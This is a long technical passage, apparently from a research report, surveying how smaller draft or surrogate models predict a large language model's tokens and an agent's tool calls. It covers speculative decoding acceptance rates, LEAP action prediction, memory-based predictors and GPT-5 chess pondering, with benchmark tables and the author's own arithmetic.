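Acceptance varied much more with the kind of word than with its position. Meng sorted the drafted tokens into numbers, operators, ordinary text, and words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which reasoning models often use when reconsidering. Agreement was highest for numbers and operators, at least 0.93 in every combination. For the last group, the acceptance rate under sampling was 0.788 with the same-family draft and 0.444 with the other.

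Eight of these words together made up only 0.85% of the text, so at an acceptance rate of 0.788 they would account for only about 2% of all rejected tokens (own arithmetic). They may still matter out of proportion to their number, because a model that writes "wait" may then abandon its approach. A predictor that misses the word could follow the old approach to a different answer, although Meng did not test how often that happens.

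Part of the difficulty is that the target often gives its top tokens nearly equal probabilities at these points. Suppose the target gives "wait" 52% and "so" 48%, while the draft model gives them 48% and 52%. Under sampling, the acceptance rate is 96%, because the two distributions are nearly the same. Under greedy decoding it is zero, because the models' top tokens differ. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, works out how far a draft model's probabilities can move from the target's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, before its top token may change. A divergence of 0.0008 is enough when the target is split 52 to 48, but a 90 to 10 split requires 0.37 (own arithmetic from Sharma's formula).

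According to Sharma, NVIDIA's serving software TensorRT-LLM can accept a drafted token that isn't the target model's top choice if its probability is close enough to the top token's. This speeds up the server, but the text may differ from what the target would have written alone.

The same effect appears when the temperature changes. Meng compared the acceptance rate with a simpler score, the share of drafted tokens that matched the target's most probable token.

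| Temperature | Matches target's top token, all words | Acceptance rate, all words | Matches target's top token, change-of-course words | Acceptance rate, change-of-course words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.785 |
| 0.6 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.636 | 0.802 |
| 0.9 | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.809 |

As the temperature rises, both the draft model and the target more often pick a token other than the most likely one. The draft model therefore predicts the target's top token less accurately, but its distribution matches the target's almost as well as before. The last two columns are based on only about 2,000 tokens per row, so the small rise in the final column may be due to chance.

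Meng trained the same-family draft model on about 10,000 correct solutions in three ways, but none made its accepted drafts meaningfully longer than the untrained model's. One version gave every token equal weight, another gave extra weight to the change-of-course words, and a third gave extra weight wherever the next token was most uncertain. With equal weights, the draft model matched the target's top token on 70.9% of the change-of-course words, up from 64.5%, but its accepted drafts still did not get longer. Giving those words extra weight reduced the matches to 55.1%.

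### Why purpose-built drafts get worse

Meng's result seems to contradict *Test-Time Speculation* (Kumar, Sanghavi and Das, 2026), which found that drafts get much worse over long outputs. The paper tested three leading draft models, EAGLE-3, DFlash and PARD, all trained specifically for speculative decoding. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the average number of tokens accepted per round on MATH-500 fell from 3.7 over the first 10,000 tokens of output to 1.5 over the last 10,000. After about 20,000 tokens, EAGLE-3 was down to 1.1 on all four tasks tested, which is practically no gain over running the target alone.

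In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the draft model EAGLE-3 gave less and less probability to the token that its target, Llama 3.1 8B, rated most likely. That probability fell to about 1 in 600 after 12,000 tokens of output. The target had not become harder to predict, since it assigned its next token with increasing certainty over the same stretch. Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data, because developers usually train such draft models on sequences of no more than about 2,000 tokens.

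Meng's draft models were complete language models and had no such mismatch, so their steady performance fits this explanation. It isn't proof, because the two studies used different targets and Meng did not run the same test on a purpose-built draft model. Meng calls running that test the most important next experiment.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the decline by training the draft model while it was drafting. The target computes its probabilities for the drafted tokens at every check, so these probabilities can serve as training data without extra computation by the target. The accepted length rose by 41% on average and by up to 72%. A surrogate could improve in the same way while it follows an agent through a long task, if it has access to the agent's token probabilities.

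Acceptance can also fall over the course of a single draft. Some draft models save time by guessing all their tokens at once, so the second guess can't take the first into account. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem", where such a model may propose "of problem". Draft models that guess one token at a time can have a related trouble, a small version of the free-running problem. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, the drafting module starts from the target's internal state, but each further guess relies more on the module's own, noisier states.

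### Which text is easiest to predict

Studies have reached different results on which tasks suit a draft model best. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) paired TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) with a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B on 200 prompts and found that chat was the easiest task for the draft model. In *PARD-2*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired a purpose-built draft model with Qwen3-8B and found that chat was by far the hardest.

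| | Chat | Code | School maths | Competition maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdellatif: average acceptance probability | 0.565 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| An and colleagues: average accepted length | 3.89 | 8.09 | 7.68 | 8.27 |

The second result is probably the better guide to current systems. Abdellatif used old models and stopped every answer after 64 tokens, so the chat replies were mostly openings, which tend to be formulaic. Abdellatif's average also weights the draft model's first, second and third choices equally, so it is not quite the α defined above. Cheng and colleagues, whose system runs in DeepSeek's own service, also report higher acceptance for code than for open-ended chat.

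Drafting does not always require a draft model. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares several drafting methods, including one that finds an earlier passage matching the latest few words and proposes whatever followed it. On InstructCoder, a set of code-editing tasks, this method averaged 7.27 tokens per round, compared with 4.18 for EAGLE-3, presumably because edited code repeats most of the original. On school mathematics it averaged only 1.41, compared with 3.02 for EAGLE-3. An agent that mostly makes small changes to files may therefore take little compute to predict token by token, although the tokens that are easy to copy are the ones it leaves unchanged.

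### Models in production

Developers of large models now often build the draft model into the target as a small module trained to guess several tokens ahead. They usually publish the average accepted length instead of the acceptance rate. The formula can convert one into the other if the published length includes the token the target adds in each round.

| Target | Drafted tokens | Accepted length | Implied acceptance rate (own arithmetic) |
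| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 2.76 | 0.70 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 7 | 3.45 | 0.73 |

*GLM-5* (2026) reports the first two lengths, measured on its developers' private prompts, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports the third, measured on a public benchmark. If the lengths don't count the target's token, the implied rates are 0.82 to 0.86 instead.

Either way, these modules agree with their targets less often than Meng's same-family draft did. That draft's task was easier, since it predicted mathematics at a fairly low temperature. It was also about a fifth of the target's size, whereas a built-in module has to be much smaller to be worth running. Larger drafts take longer to run, and with the general-purpose draft, Meng's system produced 24.3 tokens per second, about half the 46.3 that the target produced alone.

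Zeng and Zanette report results for newer models and measure how much it helps to know the target's random draws in advance. Their draft models propose a branching tree of possible continuations, so the number of tokens accepted per round can't be converted into an acceptance rate. With ordinary drafting, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 4.29 tokens per round and Nemotron 3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, accepted 5.53. These numbers rose to 4.63 and 5.80 when the draft model could use the target's Gumbel noise to choose which branches to prepare. The gain was larger when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for Llama 3.1 70B, where accepted tokens per round rose from 4.13 to 5.78 on one benchmark. A shared seed therefore helps even when the surrogate has entirely different weights from the target.

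A draft model can also estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues built one for DeepSeek-V4 with a small component that predicts whether the target will accept each token, and the server uses these predictions to decide how much of the draft to check. Under live traffic, users of the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4 received text 60 to 85% faster than with the previous drafting module. The same approach could help a predictor decide when to rely on a surrogate and when to run the full copy. Confidence scores like these are often too high, so they need adjusting first.

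### From accepted tokens to predicted decisions

All these acceptance rates are teacher-forced, because when the server rejects a drafted token, the target model replaces it and the next draft starts from the corrected text.

A draft model that predicts a whole answer in advance gets no corrections from the target model. At temperature 0.6, Meng's same-family draft could match the target on at most 92.2% of tokens, even if the two models' random choices were perfectly coordinated. If each token matched independently at that rate, the two texts would still be identical after 10 tokens 44% of the time, and after 100 tokens about 0.03% of the time (own arithmetic).

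The draft model may still often reach the same decision as the large model, because two differently worded answers can give the same result, as with the programs that Du and colleagues compared. A draft model can also match almost every token but miss the few that determine the decision.

Meng's data can't show which of these is more common, because the target corrected the draft throughout and every final answer was the target's own. A direct test would compare the target's answers with those the draft model gives when it solves each problem alone. It would also need a second run of the target, to measure how often the target agrees with itself. For agents, researchers have moved closer to such a test by training small models to draft whole actions instead of tokens.

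## A small model trained to predict an agent's actions

Agents act mostly by calling tools, and a predictor can try to guess the next call without reproducing the reasoning that leads to it. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do this for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model about fifty times its size. They aimed to make agents faster by applying the idea of speculative decoding to whole actions instead of tokens.

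### Training on the target's decisions

The researchers ran the target once over a set of training tasks. At every step, they recorded the context (the instructions, the list of tools, and the earlier actions with any results) and the action the target chose. They discarded the reasoning. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the 0.6B model, to produce the action from the context.

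This method requires neither the target's token probabilities nor human labels. Training took minutes on one GPU. Collecting the pairs took longer. On τ²-bench, one of the four benchmarks, each task takes the target about three minutes, so the 60 training tasks take about three hours in total (own arithmetic).

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Training tasks | Training pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
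| OpenAGI | Picks which of 14 tools a job needs, one after another | 250 | 1,090 |
| TaskBench | Plans calls to everyday services, including the arguments | 228 | 1,120 |
| τ²-bench | Resolves telecom support tickets with 44 tools | 60 | 932 |
| BFCL | Calls functions during a conversation with a user | 130 | 1,254 |

On OpenAGI and TaskBench the agent only writes a plan. On τ²-bench and BFCL its tools actually run, in a simulated environment.

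A prediction counts as right only if it names the same tool and the same arguments as the agent's action. (OpenAGI has no arguments, so only the tool name has to match.) An invalid call never counts as a match. Software puts both actions into a standard form before comparing them, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter, but a single different word in an argument makes the prediction wrong.

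The small model learns to imitate the target, whether or not the target is correct. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the benchmarks' official correct answers. That version agreed with the target on 50.5% of BFCL decisions and 69.9% of TaskBench decisions, while the version trained on the target's own actions agreed on 66.7% and 75.2%. The two training sets also had different contexts, so the difference in answers may not explain the whole gap. Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Vanguard*, found something similar in agents that work from screenshots. At least one of a few samples from a small model was correct about as often as the large model was, but not always on the same steps.

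### Propose, verify, commit

Suppose the small model predicts that a support agent will look up an order and then issue a refund. The system runs each predicted call in a copy of the environment, so the small model has the order details before it predicts the second action. The agent then works out its next action from three states at once: the present state, the state after the lookup, and the state after both the lookup and the refund.

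If the target also looks up the order but then escalates the case, the system commits the lookup and the escalation and discards the rest. The agent has moved two steps in roughly the time of one. If both guesses had been right, the system would also have kept the target's answer from the third starting point, and the agent would have moved three steps.

The target itself chooses every committed action in the situation where it is taken. A guess counts only if all earlier guesses in the round were right, so the small model makes every accepted guess from the target's true history. Records of the target's own runs are therefore the right training data. For the same reason, the agreement figures below are teacher-forced, meaning that the small model predicts each action from the target's true history rather than from its own earlier guesses.

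Guesses further ahead were no worse, provided the earlier ones were right. On OpenAGI, the target accepted 71% of first guesses and 80% of third guesses that followed two correct ones.

### How often the small model agrees

Xu and colleagues compared four predictors on tasks outside the training set. The ± figures are standard errors, which reflect the limited number of tasks.

| Benchmark | 0.6B, untrained | 0.6B, trained | Target without reasoning | Target again, with reasoning |
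| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAGI | 12.8% ± 1.6 | 75.0% ± 3.1 | 76.6% ± 2.3 | 97.3% ± 0.9 |
| TaskBench | 25.0% ± 1.8 | 75.2% ± 3.0 | 84.8% ± 2.2 | 96.9% ± 0.9 |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% ± 1.1 | 63.7% ± 4.4 | 42.5% ± 2.6 | 65.0% ± 4.0 |
| BFCL | 2.0% ± 1.8 | 66.7% ± 6.0 | 62.6% ± 3.7 | 91.9% ± 3.2 |

Training mattered far more than model size. Larger draft models with the same training did somewhat better, and a 4B model reached 79% on OpenAGI and 80% on BFCL.

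The BFCL score makes the small model look like a better predictor than it is. The score covers 99 decisions from ten tasks. In 36 of those decisions, the target ended its turn, and the small model got 35 of them right. It matched only 31 of the other 63, which were tool calls, or 49%. A predictor that always guessed "end the turn" would score 36% overall (own arithmetic).

### When the surrogate does as well as the target

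On τ²-bench, the trained model scored 1.3 points below the target's agreement with itself. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so this gap is too small to distinguish from noise. The 1.7B and 4B versions scored 68.1% and 69.5%, slightly above the target's self-agreement.

The researchers recorded the target's τ²-bench actions while sampling its tokens at temperature 0.6. To measure self-agreement, they ran it three more times at temperature zero and took the most common action. The 65.0% therefore measures how well the target's temperature-zero choice predicts an action it sampled at temperature 0.6. The best guess at a sampled action is the most probable one, but choosing the most probable token at each step of the reasoning does not always lead to that action. A small model trained on hundreds of sampled actions may learn which action is more common in a given situation,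 which would explain how it could predict the target better than the target predicts itself. The differences could also be chance, since they come from only 14 tasks. The researchers also seem to have used those tasks to choose between versions of the adapter, which would slightly inflate the trained models' scores.

Xu and colleagues found that a greedy target repeated every decision on every task when no other requests shared its server, so a copy run under the same conditions would have been right 100% of the time. When the small model worked alongside a greedy target on the 40 test tasks, its first guess in each round was right 64% of the time. The small model matches the target's self-agreement only when a copy can't reproduce the target's random draws.

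On OpenAGI, the target's choices are nearly repeatable, and the small model scores 75.0%, compared with 97.3% for a second run. Someone who needs better than 75% therefore has a reason to run the copy. On τ²-bench, with a sampling target and an unknown seed, a single run of the copy would apparently be no improvement over the small model.

### Whole runs

The agent often took a different path than it did alone, even though every committed action was the target's own. The researchers audited 938 accelerated runs and confirmed that every action matched the target's output in that context. They then checked how many runs had the same decisions from start to finish as the target's run without the small model.

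| Benchmark | Average steps per task | Runs identical to the target's run alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAGI | 4.2 | 95.5% |
| TaskBench | 5.0 | 82.8% |
| BFCL | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| τ²-bench | 13.9 | 1.3% |

The differences between runs come mainly from the batching effect that Thinking Machines Lab described, which occurs here because the target checks several contexts at once. When Xu and colleagues made the server process one request at a time, the number of identical runs rose from 50 to 57 out of 60 on TaskBench and from 0 to 8 out of 20 on τ²-bench. They did not find the source of the remaining differences.

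If the chance of a different decision were the same at every step, it would be about 27% per step based on the τ²-bench figure and about 10% based on the BFCL figure (own arithmetic). At the τ²-bench rate, an exact copy on a server with a different load would diverge from the agent's actions within a few steps.

Task results were much more stable. On τ²-bench, 37 of the 40 tasks got the same score, pass or fail, with and without the small model. The target alone passed 22 of the 40, and two unrelated sets of results with that pass rate would match on about half the tasks (own arithmetic), so the agreement is well above chance. But pass or fail is a coarse measure, and two failed runs may have had quite different effects on a customer's account.

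The small model is unlikely to predict a whole run correctly on its own. In these tests, it predicted at most five actions ahead before the target corrected it. If its misses were independent, it would get an entire OpenAGI plan right about 30% of the time, far below the 95.5% of runs in which the target repeated itself. It would get an entire τ²-bench run right about 0.2% of the time (both estimates are own arithmetic). A copy also has almost no chance of predicting the full sequence of actions on τ²-bench unless its server is controlled very tightly.

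### What the reasoning settles

The target model run without reasoning is a poor surrogate on some tasks, even though it has the same weights as the agent. On τ²-bench, it matched the decisions it made with reasoning 42.5% of the time, 21 percentage points below a model one-fiftieth its size trained on those decisions. On the planning benchmarks, it predicted at least as well as the small model.

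In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) show that Qwen3-32B usually picks a tool, such as web search, almost immediately and works out the arguments, such as the search query, as it reasons. They interrupted the model just after its first token and forced it to write a tool call. On GAIA, a set of research questions, the tool's name was right 98.3% of the time, but the arguments matched exactly only 7.6% of the time. The arguments matched 61.0% of the time when the model had written 80% of its reasoning, and 97.5% at the end. Across five benchmarks, the early guess at the tool's name was right 74.6% to 99.6% of the time.

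In these early guesses on GAIA, the model gave the tool's name an average probability of 0.90 when the name was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. A predictor could therefore act on the confident guesses and wait for more reasoning on the others. However, the name's probability is a weaker guide to whether the arguments are right, and most of the errors are in the arguments.

When neither model has been trained to predict the agent's actions, the agent's own early guess still tends to be more accurate than that of a smaller model from the same family. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors of a Qwen3-4B agent on airline customer-service tasks, again requiring the exact tool and arguments. A 0.6B model was right 16.8% of the time, a 1.7B model 25.4%, and the agent itself 37.2%. The researchers then trained the agent to predict its own next call, alternating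 this with training on the tasks themselves. Its average prediction score over five benchmarks rose from 29.1% to 61.2%, and its success rate on the tasks did not fall. A developer can therefore train an agent to be easier to predict, although only the developer can do this and the training slightly changes the agent.

Whether to save compute by using a smaller model or by skipping reasoning seems to depend on the action being predicted. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that alternate between searching the web and opening pages. They tested two predictors, a small model that reasoned before answering and the agent's own large model answering immediately. The small model wrote search queries closer in meaning to the agent's, but the large model was better at predicting which page the agent would open and what it would look for there.

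To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers replaced one kind of action at a time and measured how many of 103 GAIA questions the agent answered correctly. They tested two model families, MiroThinker (72B and 8B) and Qwen3 (32B and 4B).

| Who chooses the action | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large model with reasoning, for everything | 63.1% | 29.1% |
| Searches: small model with reasoning | 63.1% | 29.1% |
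| Searches: large model without reasoning | 57.3% | 23.3% |
| Page visits: small model with reasoning | 56.3% | 22.3% |
| Page visits: large model without reasoning | 64.1% | 28.2% |

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to how open the choice is. A search query can be almost anything, whereas a page visit is a choice from a short list of results, which leaves less to work out. The agents wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as much reasoning before a search as before a page visit. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning made the models much more certain of their search queries but only a little more certain of their page choices.

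The pattern is the same in both families, but the gaps are only six or seven questions out of 103 (own arithmetic). The table also measures success, which is a loose guide to prediction accuracy because different queries can lead to the same answer. DualSpec accepts a small model's action if the large model rates it as making progress, even if the large model would have generated a different one. Its speed-up, about twofold on average, is therefore not evidence that the small models predicted the agent's exact actions.

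### What a prediction costs

On τ²-bench, the target took about 12.4 seconds per step, and the trained 0.6B model took 1.4% of that time per guess, or about 0.17 seconds (own arithmetic). The small model can therefore make about 70 guesses at the next action in the time it takes to run the copy once.

For speeding up an agent, Xu and colleagues give a formula that weighs accuracy against the time spent guessing. When tools respond quickly, it is

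speed-up ≈ c / (β + D)

where c is the average number of actions committed per round, D is the time spent on guesses, and β is the wait for the target to check them. D and β are in units of one ordinary target step. β is usually a little above 1 because a round has to wait for the slowest of the checks it uses.

On OpenAGI, the trained small model had c = 2.05, β = 1.19 and D = 0.18, which gives a predicted speed-up of 1.50. The target without reasoning was slightly more accurate (c = 2.19), but its guesses took over three times as long (D = 0.61). With β = 1.27, its predicted speed-up was only 1.16. The measured speed-ups were 1.51 and 1.16. The few points of extra agreement did not make up for the slower guesses, and for the same reason the 4B draft gave a smaller speed-up than the 1.7B draft on both planning benchmarks.

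Across all four benchmarks and two targets, the 0.6B drafts made the agents 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. Like speculative decoding, the method saves time but not computation. On τ²-bench, the target generated 16% more tokens than it would have alone.

### New tasks and new settings

The trained model relies partly on having seen similar tasks. Of the 63 OpenAGI test tasks, 40 had a sequence of actions that also occurred in training. Agreement was 82.2% on those 40 and 64.5% on the other 23. The unfamiliar tasks were no harder to predict in general, since the target scored about 76% on both groups without reasoning and at least 96% on both with it.

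More training mostly improved scores on the familiar tasks. A version trained for longer scored 77.1% overall, with 86.4% on familiar tasks and 63.2% on unfamiliar ones. With a quarter of the examples (270 pairs), the overall score fell only to 71.5%, and the score on unfamiliar tasks was 66.7%. A few hundred examples therefore give the small model most of its accuracy, and more of the same kind do not help it much with new sequences. A new sequence does not always mean a poor prediction, though, since agreement on TaskBench was 75.2% even though none of its test sequences appeared in the training data.

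The adapters did much worse on a different benchmark. The one trained on TaskBench matched the target on 23.3% of OpenAGI decisions, and the one trained on OpenAGI matched it on 29.6% of TaskBench decisions. The untrained model scored 13.3% and 25.3% on the same tests, so most of the benefit of training was lost. In the other pairings, the adapters did about as well as the untrained model. Part of the failure may come from differences in format, since an adapter trained to produce only tool names has had no practice with arguments. Whatever the cause, a surrogate's reliability on one job is weak evidence that it will be reliable on another, even when the target is the same.

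A surrogate can also learn while in use, because every action the target takes is another training example. Xu and colleagues started with the untrained 0.6B model and retrained it after each batch of tasks.

| τ²-bench tasks completed | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 33.6% |
| 20 | 57.5% |
| 40 | 58.4% |
| 60 | 66.4% |

On OpenAGI, agreement reached 53% after 25 tasks and 74% after 250. An agent that regularly deals with the same target could therefore build a usable surrogate from a few dozen encounters, but it would need to see what the target sees, including the target's instructions and tool results.

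### Prediction from records of past runs

Records can also help a predictor that hasn't been trained on them. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, notes on an agent's earlier tasks and asked it to predict the agent's next step. The agent was GPT-5.4 or GPT-5-mini, depending on the benchmark, and the predictor had no access to its weights.

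The notes came from three sources. A table recorded how often each type of action followed every other type, and in which cases the task succeeded. A store of past episodes supplied the situations most similar to the current one, including some the predictor had got wrong. The predictor also got a warning from a list of repeated errors once it had made the same mistake three times.

Four of the six benchmarks measured predictions of the agent's actions, with an exact match on the arguments.

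| Benchmark | Without memory | Best version with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (using websites) | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| τ²-bench (retail and airline service) | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA (answering questions from Wikipedia) | 20.5% | 27.5% |

Li and colleagues' largest reported gain, from 16.3% to 40.0% in a simulated household, is in predicting what the environment would return, not what the agent would do. The right-hand column also shows the best result from six versions on each benchmark, which slightly favours memory.

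These scores are far below the 63.7% that the trained model reached on τ²-bench, but the two tests differ. Li and colleagues used other parts of the benchmark and a different target, and on τ²-bench and HotpotQA their predictor had to predict the result of the current action before it could predict the next action. Scores also varied by predictor. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model they tried, reached 30.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4-mini reached 24.2%.

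Experience also helped less than when Xu and colleagues retrained their model. On the two web benchmarks, memory added 3 to 5 points, and this advantage did not clearly grow as the records accumulated. Web pages contain details, such as the index numbers of buttons, that past visits to other pages do not reveal.

Li and colleagues also split the runs by whether the agent succeeded. With memory, the predictor was right on 34.6% of the steps in successful HotpotQA runs and 18.5% in failed ones. The corresponding figures were 28.3% and 21.0% on WebArena, and 21.2% and 17.0% on τ²-bench. Successful runs tend to follow a routine, which past records capture well. An agent that is about to fail has often left that routine, so the predictor is least accurate on the runs where someone would want advance warning of failure.

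## Predicting a chess opponent from the same model with less reasoning

Someone who has no record of a target's behaviour but can query the same model can predict the target by asking that model to answer quickly. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Speculative Actions* on chess games in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, played both sides. They only turned the reasoning down, whereas Xu and colleagues switched their target's reasoning off.

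Chess programs have long made similar use of their opponent's thinking time, a technique called *pondering*. The program predicts the opponent's move and starts working out its reply. Himstedt (2005) extended the idea to several processors, which search ahead on predicted moves before the opponent's turn has begun.

### The experiment

Each player's real moves came from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. While one player was thinking, the other did the following:

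1. It ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and a prompt designed for speed, and got one, two or three guesses at the opponent's move, in order of confidence.
2. For each guess, it started to work out a reply to the position that the guessed move would produce.
3. When the real move arrived, it kept the prepared reply if one of the guesses was right. Otherwise it discarded all the replies and started again from the real position.

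A wrong guess wastes computation but never puts a move on the board, so the researchers call the method *lossless*.

| Guesses | Rounds in which one was right | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% |

These are averages over five runs of 30 steps each. If every step counted as a round, 54.7% is 82 hits out of 150, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points (own arithmetic). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because positions from the same game resemble each other. Probably by chance, the third guess added more hits than the second, although the model was less confident in it.

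The real move was on the model's list of three in 54.7% of rounds, but its single guess was right only 31.3% of the time. That is still far better than picking a legal move at random, since a typical position has 30 or more. A player preparing replies can use the whole list, because preparing extra replies only takes more computation, but someone who has to act on a single prediction, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, can use only one guess.

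Traditional chess programs seem to predict each other better than this. In *Pondering?*, a 2009 discussion among chess programmers, Robert Hyatt said that his program predicted its opponent's move correctly over 60% of the time in most games, with one guess per move. Those programs all search for the strongest move, so they often agree on it. GPT-5 may play less consistently. Ye and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5 at high effort chooses the same move when given the same position again, so even a perfect copy may have missed some of the same moves.

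### What less reasoning misses

Ye and colleagues report that using the same model as the predictor and the target, with different prompts, gave the most accurate predictions while keeping them fast. They do not publish chess results for other predictors or explain why this one did best. It probably did best because the low-effort version has the target's weights, and therefore its knowledge of openings and its typical mistakes. A different model might predict a better move that the target would not play.

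The low-effort version misses anything the target discovers only through longer reasoning. Suppose the target can capture an undefended pawn, but doing so loses its queen four moves later. The low-effort version sees the free pawn and predicts the capture, but the target reasons far enough to see the loss and plays a different move.

In the programmers' discussion, H G Muller argued that long thinking is a sign of such a change. An opponent often thinks for a long time because it has switched to another move, while the prediction, which comes from a shallower search, is still the old move. Predictions should therefore tend to be right when the opponent thinks briefly and wrong when it thinks for a long time. He added that a program could predict 60% of moves correctly and still waste 90% of its pondering time on wrong predictions. For example, this would happen if the opponent thought for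 one minute on each of six predictable moves and 13.5 minutes on each of four unpredictable ones (own arithmetic).

Muller was describing conventional chess programs, and Ye and colleagues do not break down GPT-5's hits by thinking time. But they did find a related weakness when they used language models to tune a Linux setting to reduce delays. A fast model that changed the setting every second soon stopped improving, at a delay of 36.2 milliseconds. When a slower model reviewed the results every 10 to 15 seconds, the two reached 30.3 milliseconds. The fast model's final choice was therefore a poor guide to where more reasoning would lead.

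### Customer service and web searches

Ye and colleagues also tried to predict an agent's tool calls in the retail part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The predictor had to guess the customer's next message, then which tools the agent would call in response and with what arguments. It predicted between 22% and 38% of calls correctly.

The predictors were three sizes of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Stronger models did better, and pooling the guesses of two comparable models did better than using either alone. Predictions with the smallest budgets took 2 to 3 seconds, while a customer typing 40 words a minute would need about 30 seconds for a typical message. Within those 30 seconds, pairs of models scored about 34%, so the top score of 38% apparently came from slower predictors.

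The paper concludes that the agent could answer without waiting for its tools in roughly a third of turns. The true share may be lower, because the paper's score counts calls rather than turns. An agent that needs three calls to answer a customer can reply immediately only if the predictor got all three right.

Running a guessed action in advance is also riskier here than in chess, because seven of the benchmark's 15 tools change data, for instance by cancelling an order. Looking up the wrong order does little harm, but cancelling the wrong order might, so Ye and colleagues limit the method to actions that the system can reverse. A later system, *AOSpec* (2026), runs guessed actions in an isolated copy of the environment and excludes actions whose effects it can't contain.

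The third test used HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions. A fast model guessed what the current search would return, and the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose its next search based on that guess. The prediction therefore came from running the real agent on a guessed input. With three guesses, the predicted next call matched the real one up to 46% of the time.

A prediction counted only if it matched exactly, so "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" did not count when the actual search was "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list". Stronger predictors often scored lower than weaker ones, which the researchers attribute to the stronger models' more varied and specific wording. Stronger models scored higher in the retail test, where a call often has to include an order number or a customer's name. As in Zhong and colleagues' tests, the best surrogate seems to depend on how open the choice is.

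### A prediction has to arrive before the decision

Predicting an opponent's move is useful only if the prediction arrives before the move. An exact copy of the opponent, started at the same moment on similar hardware, would finish at about the same time. Its prediction might be more accurate than a low-effort version's, but it would usually come too late to help. It can arrive in time only if the copy runs on faster hardware or gets the input earlier.

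Running a copy of an agent can take a long time. Ye and colleagues report that a complete run takes roughly 5 to 30 minutes for a research report, 10 to 20 minutes for tasks on a computer's operating system, 30 to 45 minutes for building a data pipeline, and an hour for a game of chess. A later section covers what these runs cost.

For a long run in which the predictor looks one step ahead, Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the share of time saved:

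share saved = p / (1 + p) × R / (R + G)

Here p is the probability that at least one guess leads to the correct next call. R is the average time the target takes per step, and G is the average time the predictor takes to guess. The second fraction, the *speed factor*, is close to 1 when guesses are almost instant and one half when a guess takes as long as the real decision.

The first fraction is smaller than p because the method makes no new prediction during a step it has already prepared. A miss uses one step and a hit uses two, so each attempt averages 1 + p steps and p hits. Even a perfect predictor gets a hit on only every other step. If its guesses were also instant, each pair of steps would take as long as one step, halving the run time.

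Suppose one of the guesses is right half the time, the target takes 60 seconds per move, and the guesses take 15 seconds. The first fraction is 0.5/1.5, or one third, and the speed factor is 60/75, or 0.8, so the formula gives a saving of about 27% (own arithmetic).

This is too optimistic, because the proof ignores the time the player must wait for the opponent to move before using a prepared reply. Suppose the opponent takes 60 seconds to move, the guess arrives after 15, and the reply takes another 20. The reply is ready after 35 seconds, but the player still has to wait until 60 to use it. The player saves the 20 seconds that the reply would have taken, whereas the proof counts the 45 seconds between the guess and the move.

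How much the delay reduces the saving depends on how thinking times vary. The paper assumes an exponential distribution, which has many short times and a few very long ones. Under that assumption, including the delay halves the saving, to 13% in the example and at most a quarter in general. If every move takes equally long, the saving is p/(1+p) × (1 − G/R), which is 25% in the example and can still approach one half (own arithmetic).

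The measured saving in chess, 19.5%, falls between these two cases. With three guesses and a success rate of 54.7%, instant guesses would save 18% under the exponential assumption and 35% if all moves took equally long (own arithmetic). Ye and colleagues point out that some correct guesses save very little because the reply is obvious and would have taken little time anyway.

Predicting further ahead can raise the limit. Ye and colleagues calculate that if the predictor keeps extending its guesses until the real decision arrives, the saving over a long run is p × (1 − G/R). That would be 37.5% in the example (own arithmetic), and close to 100% for a perfect predictor with instant guesses. LEAP similarly guesses several actions ahead. In chess, though, the predictor would have to guess the player's own future moves as well as the opponent's.

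### When another guess is worth making

Each additional guess starts another full-effort reply, which the player will probably throw away. Ye and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The player ranks the guesses by their estimated chance of being right and keeps adding them as long as

added chance of a hit × value of a hit ≥ cost of preparing one more reply

A hit is worth slightly less than the time it saves, because the player then makes no prediction on the next step.

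Suppose a correct guess is worth 6 cents, each prepared reply costs 1 cent, and the three most likely moves have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%. Preparing for these moves is worth 3, 1.2 and 0.6 cents on average, respectively, so the player should prepare for only the first two (own arithmetic).

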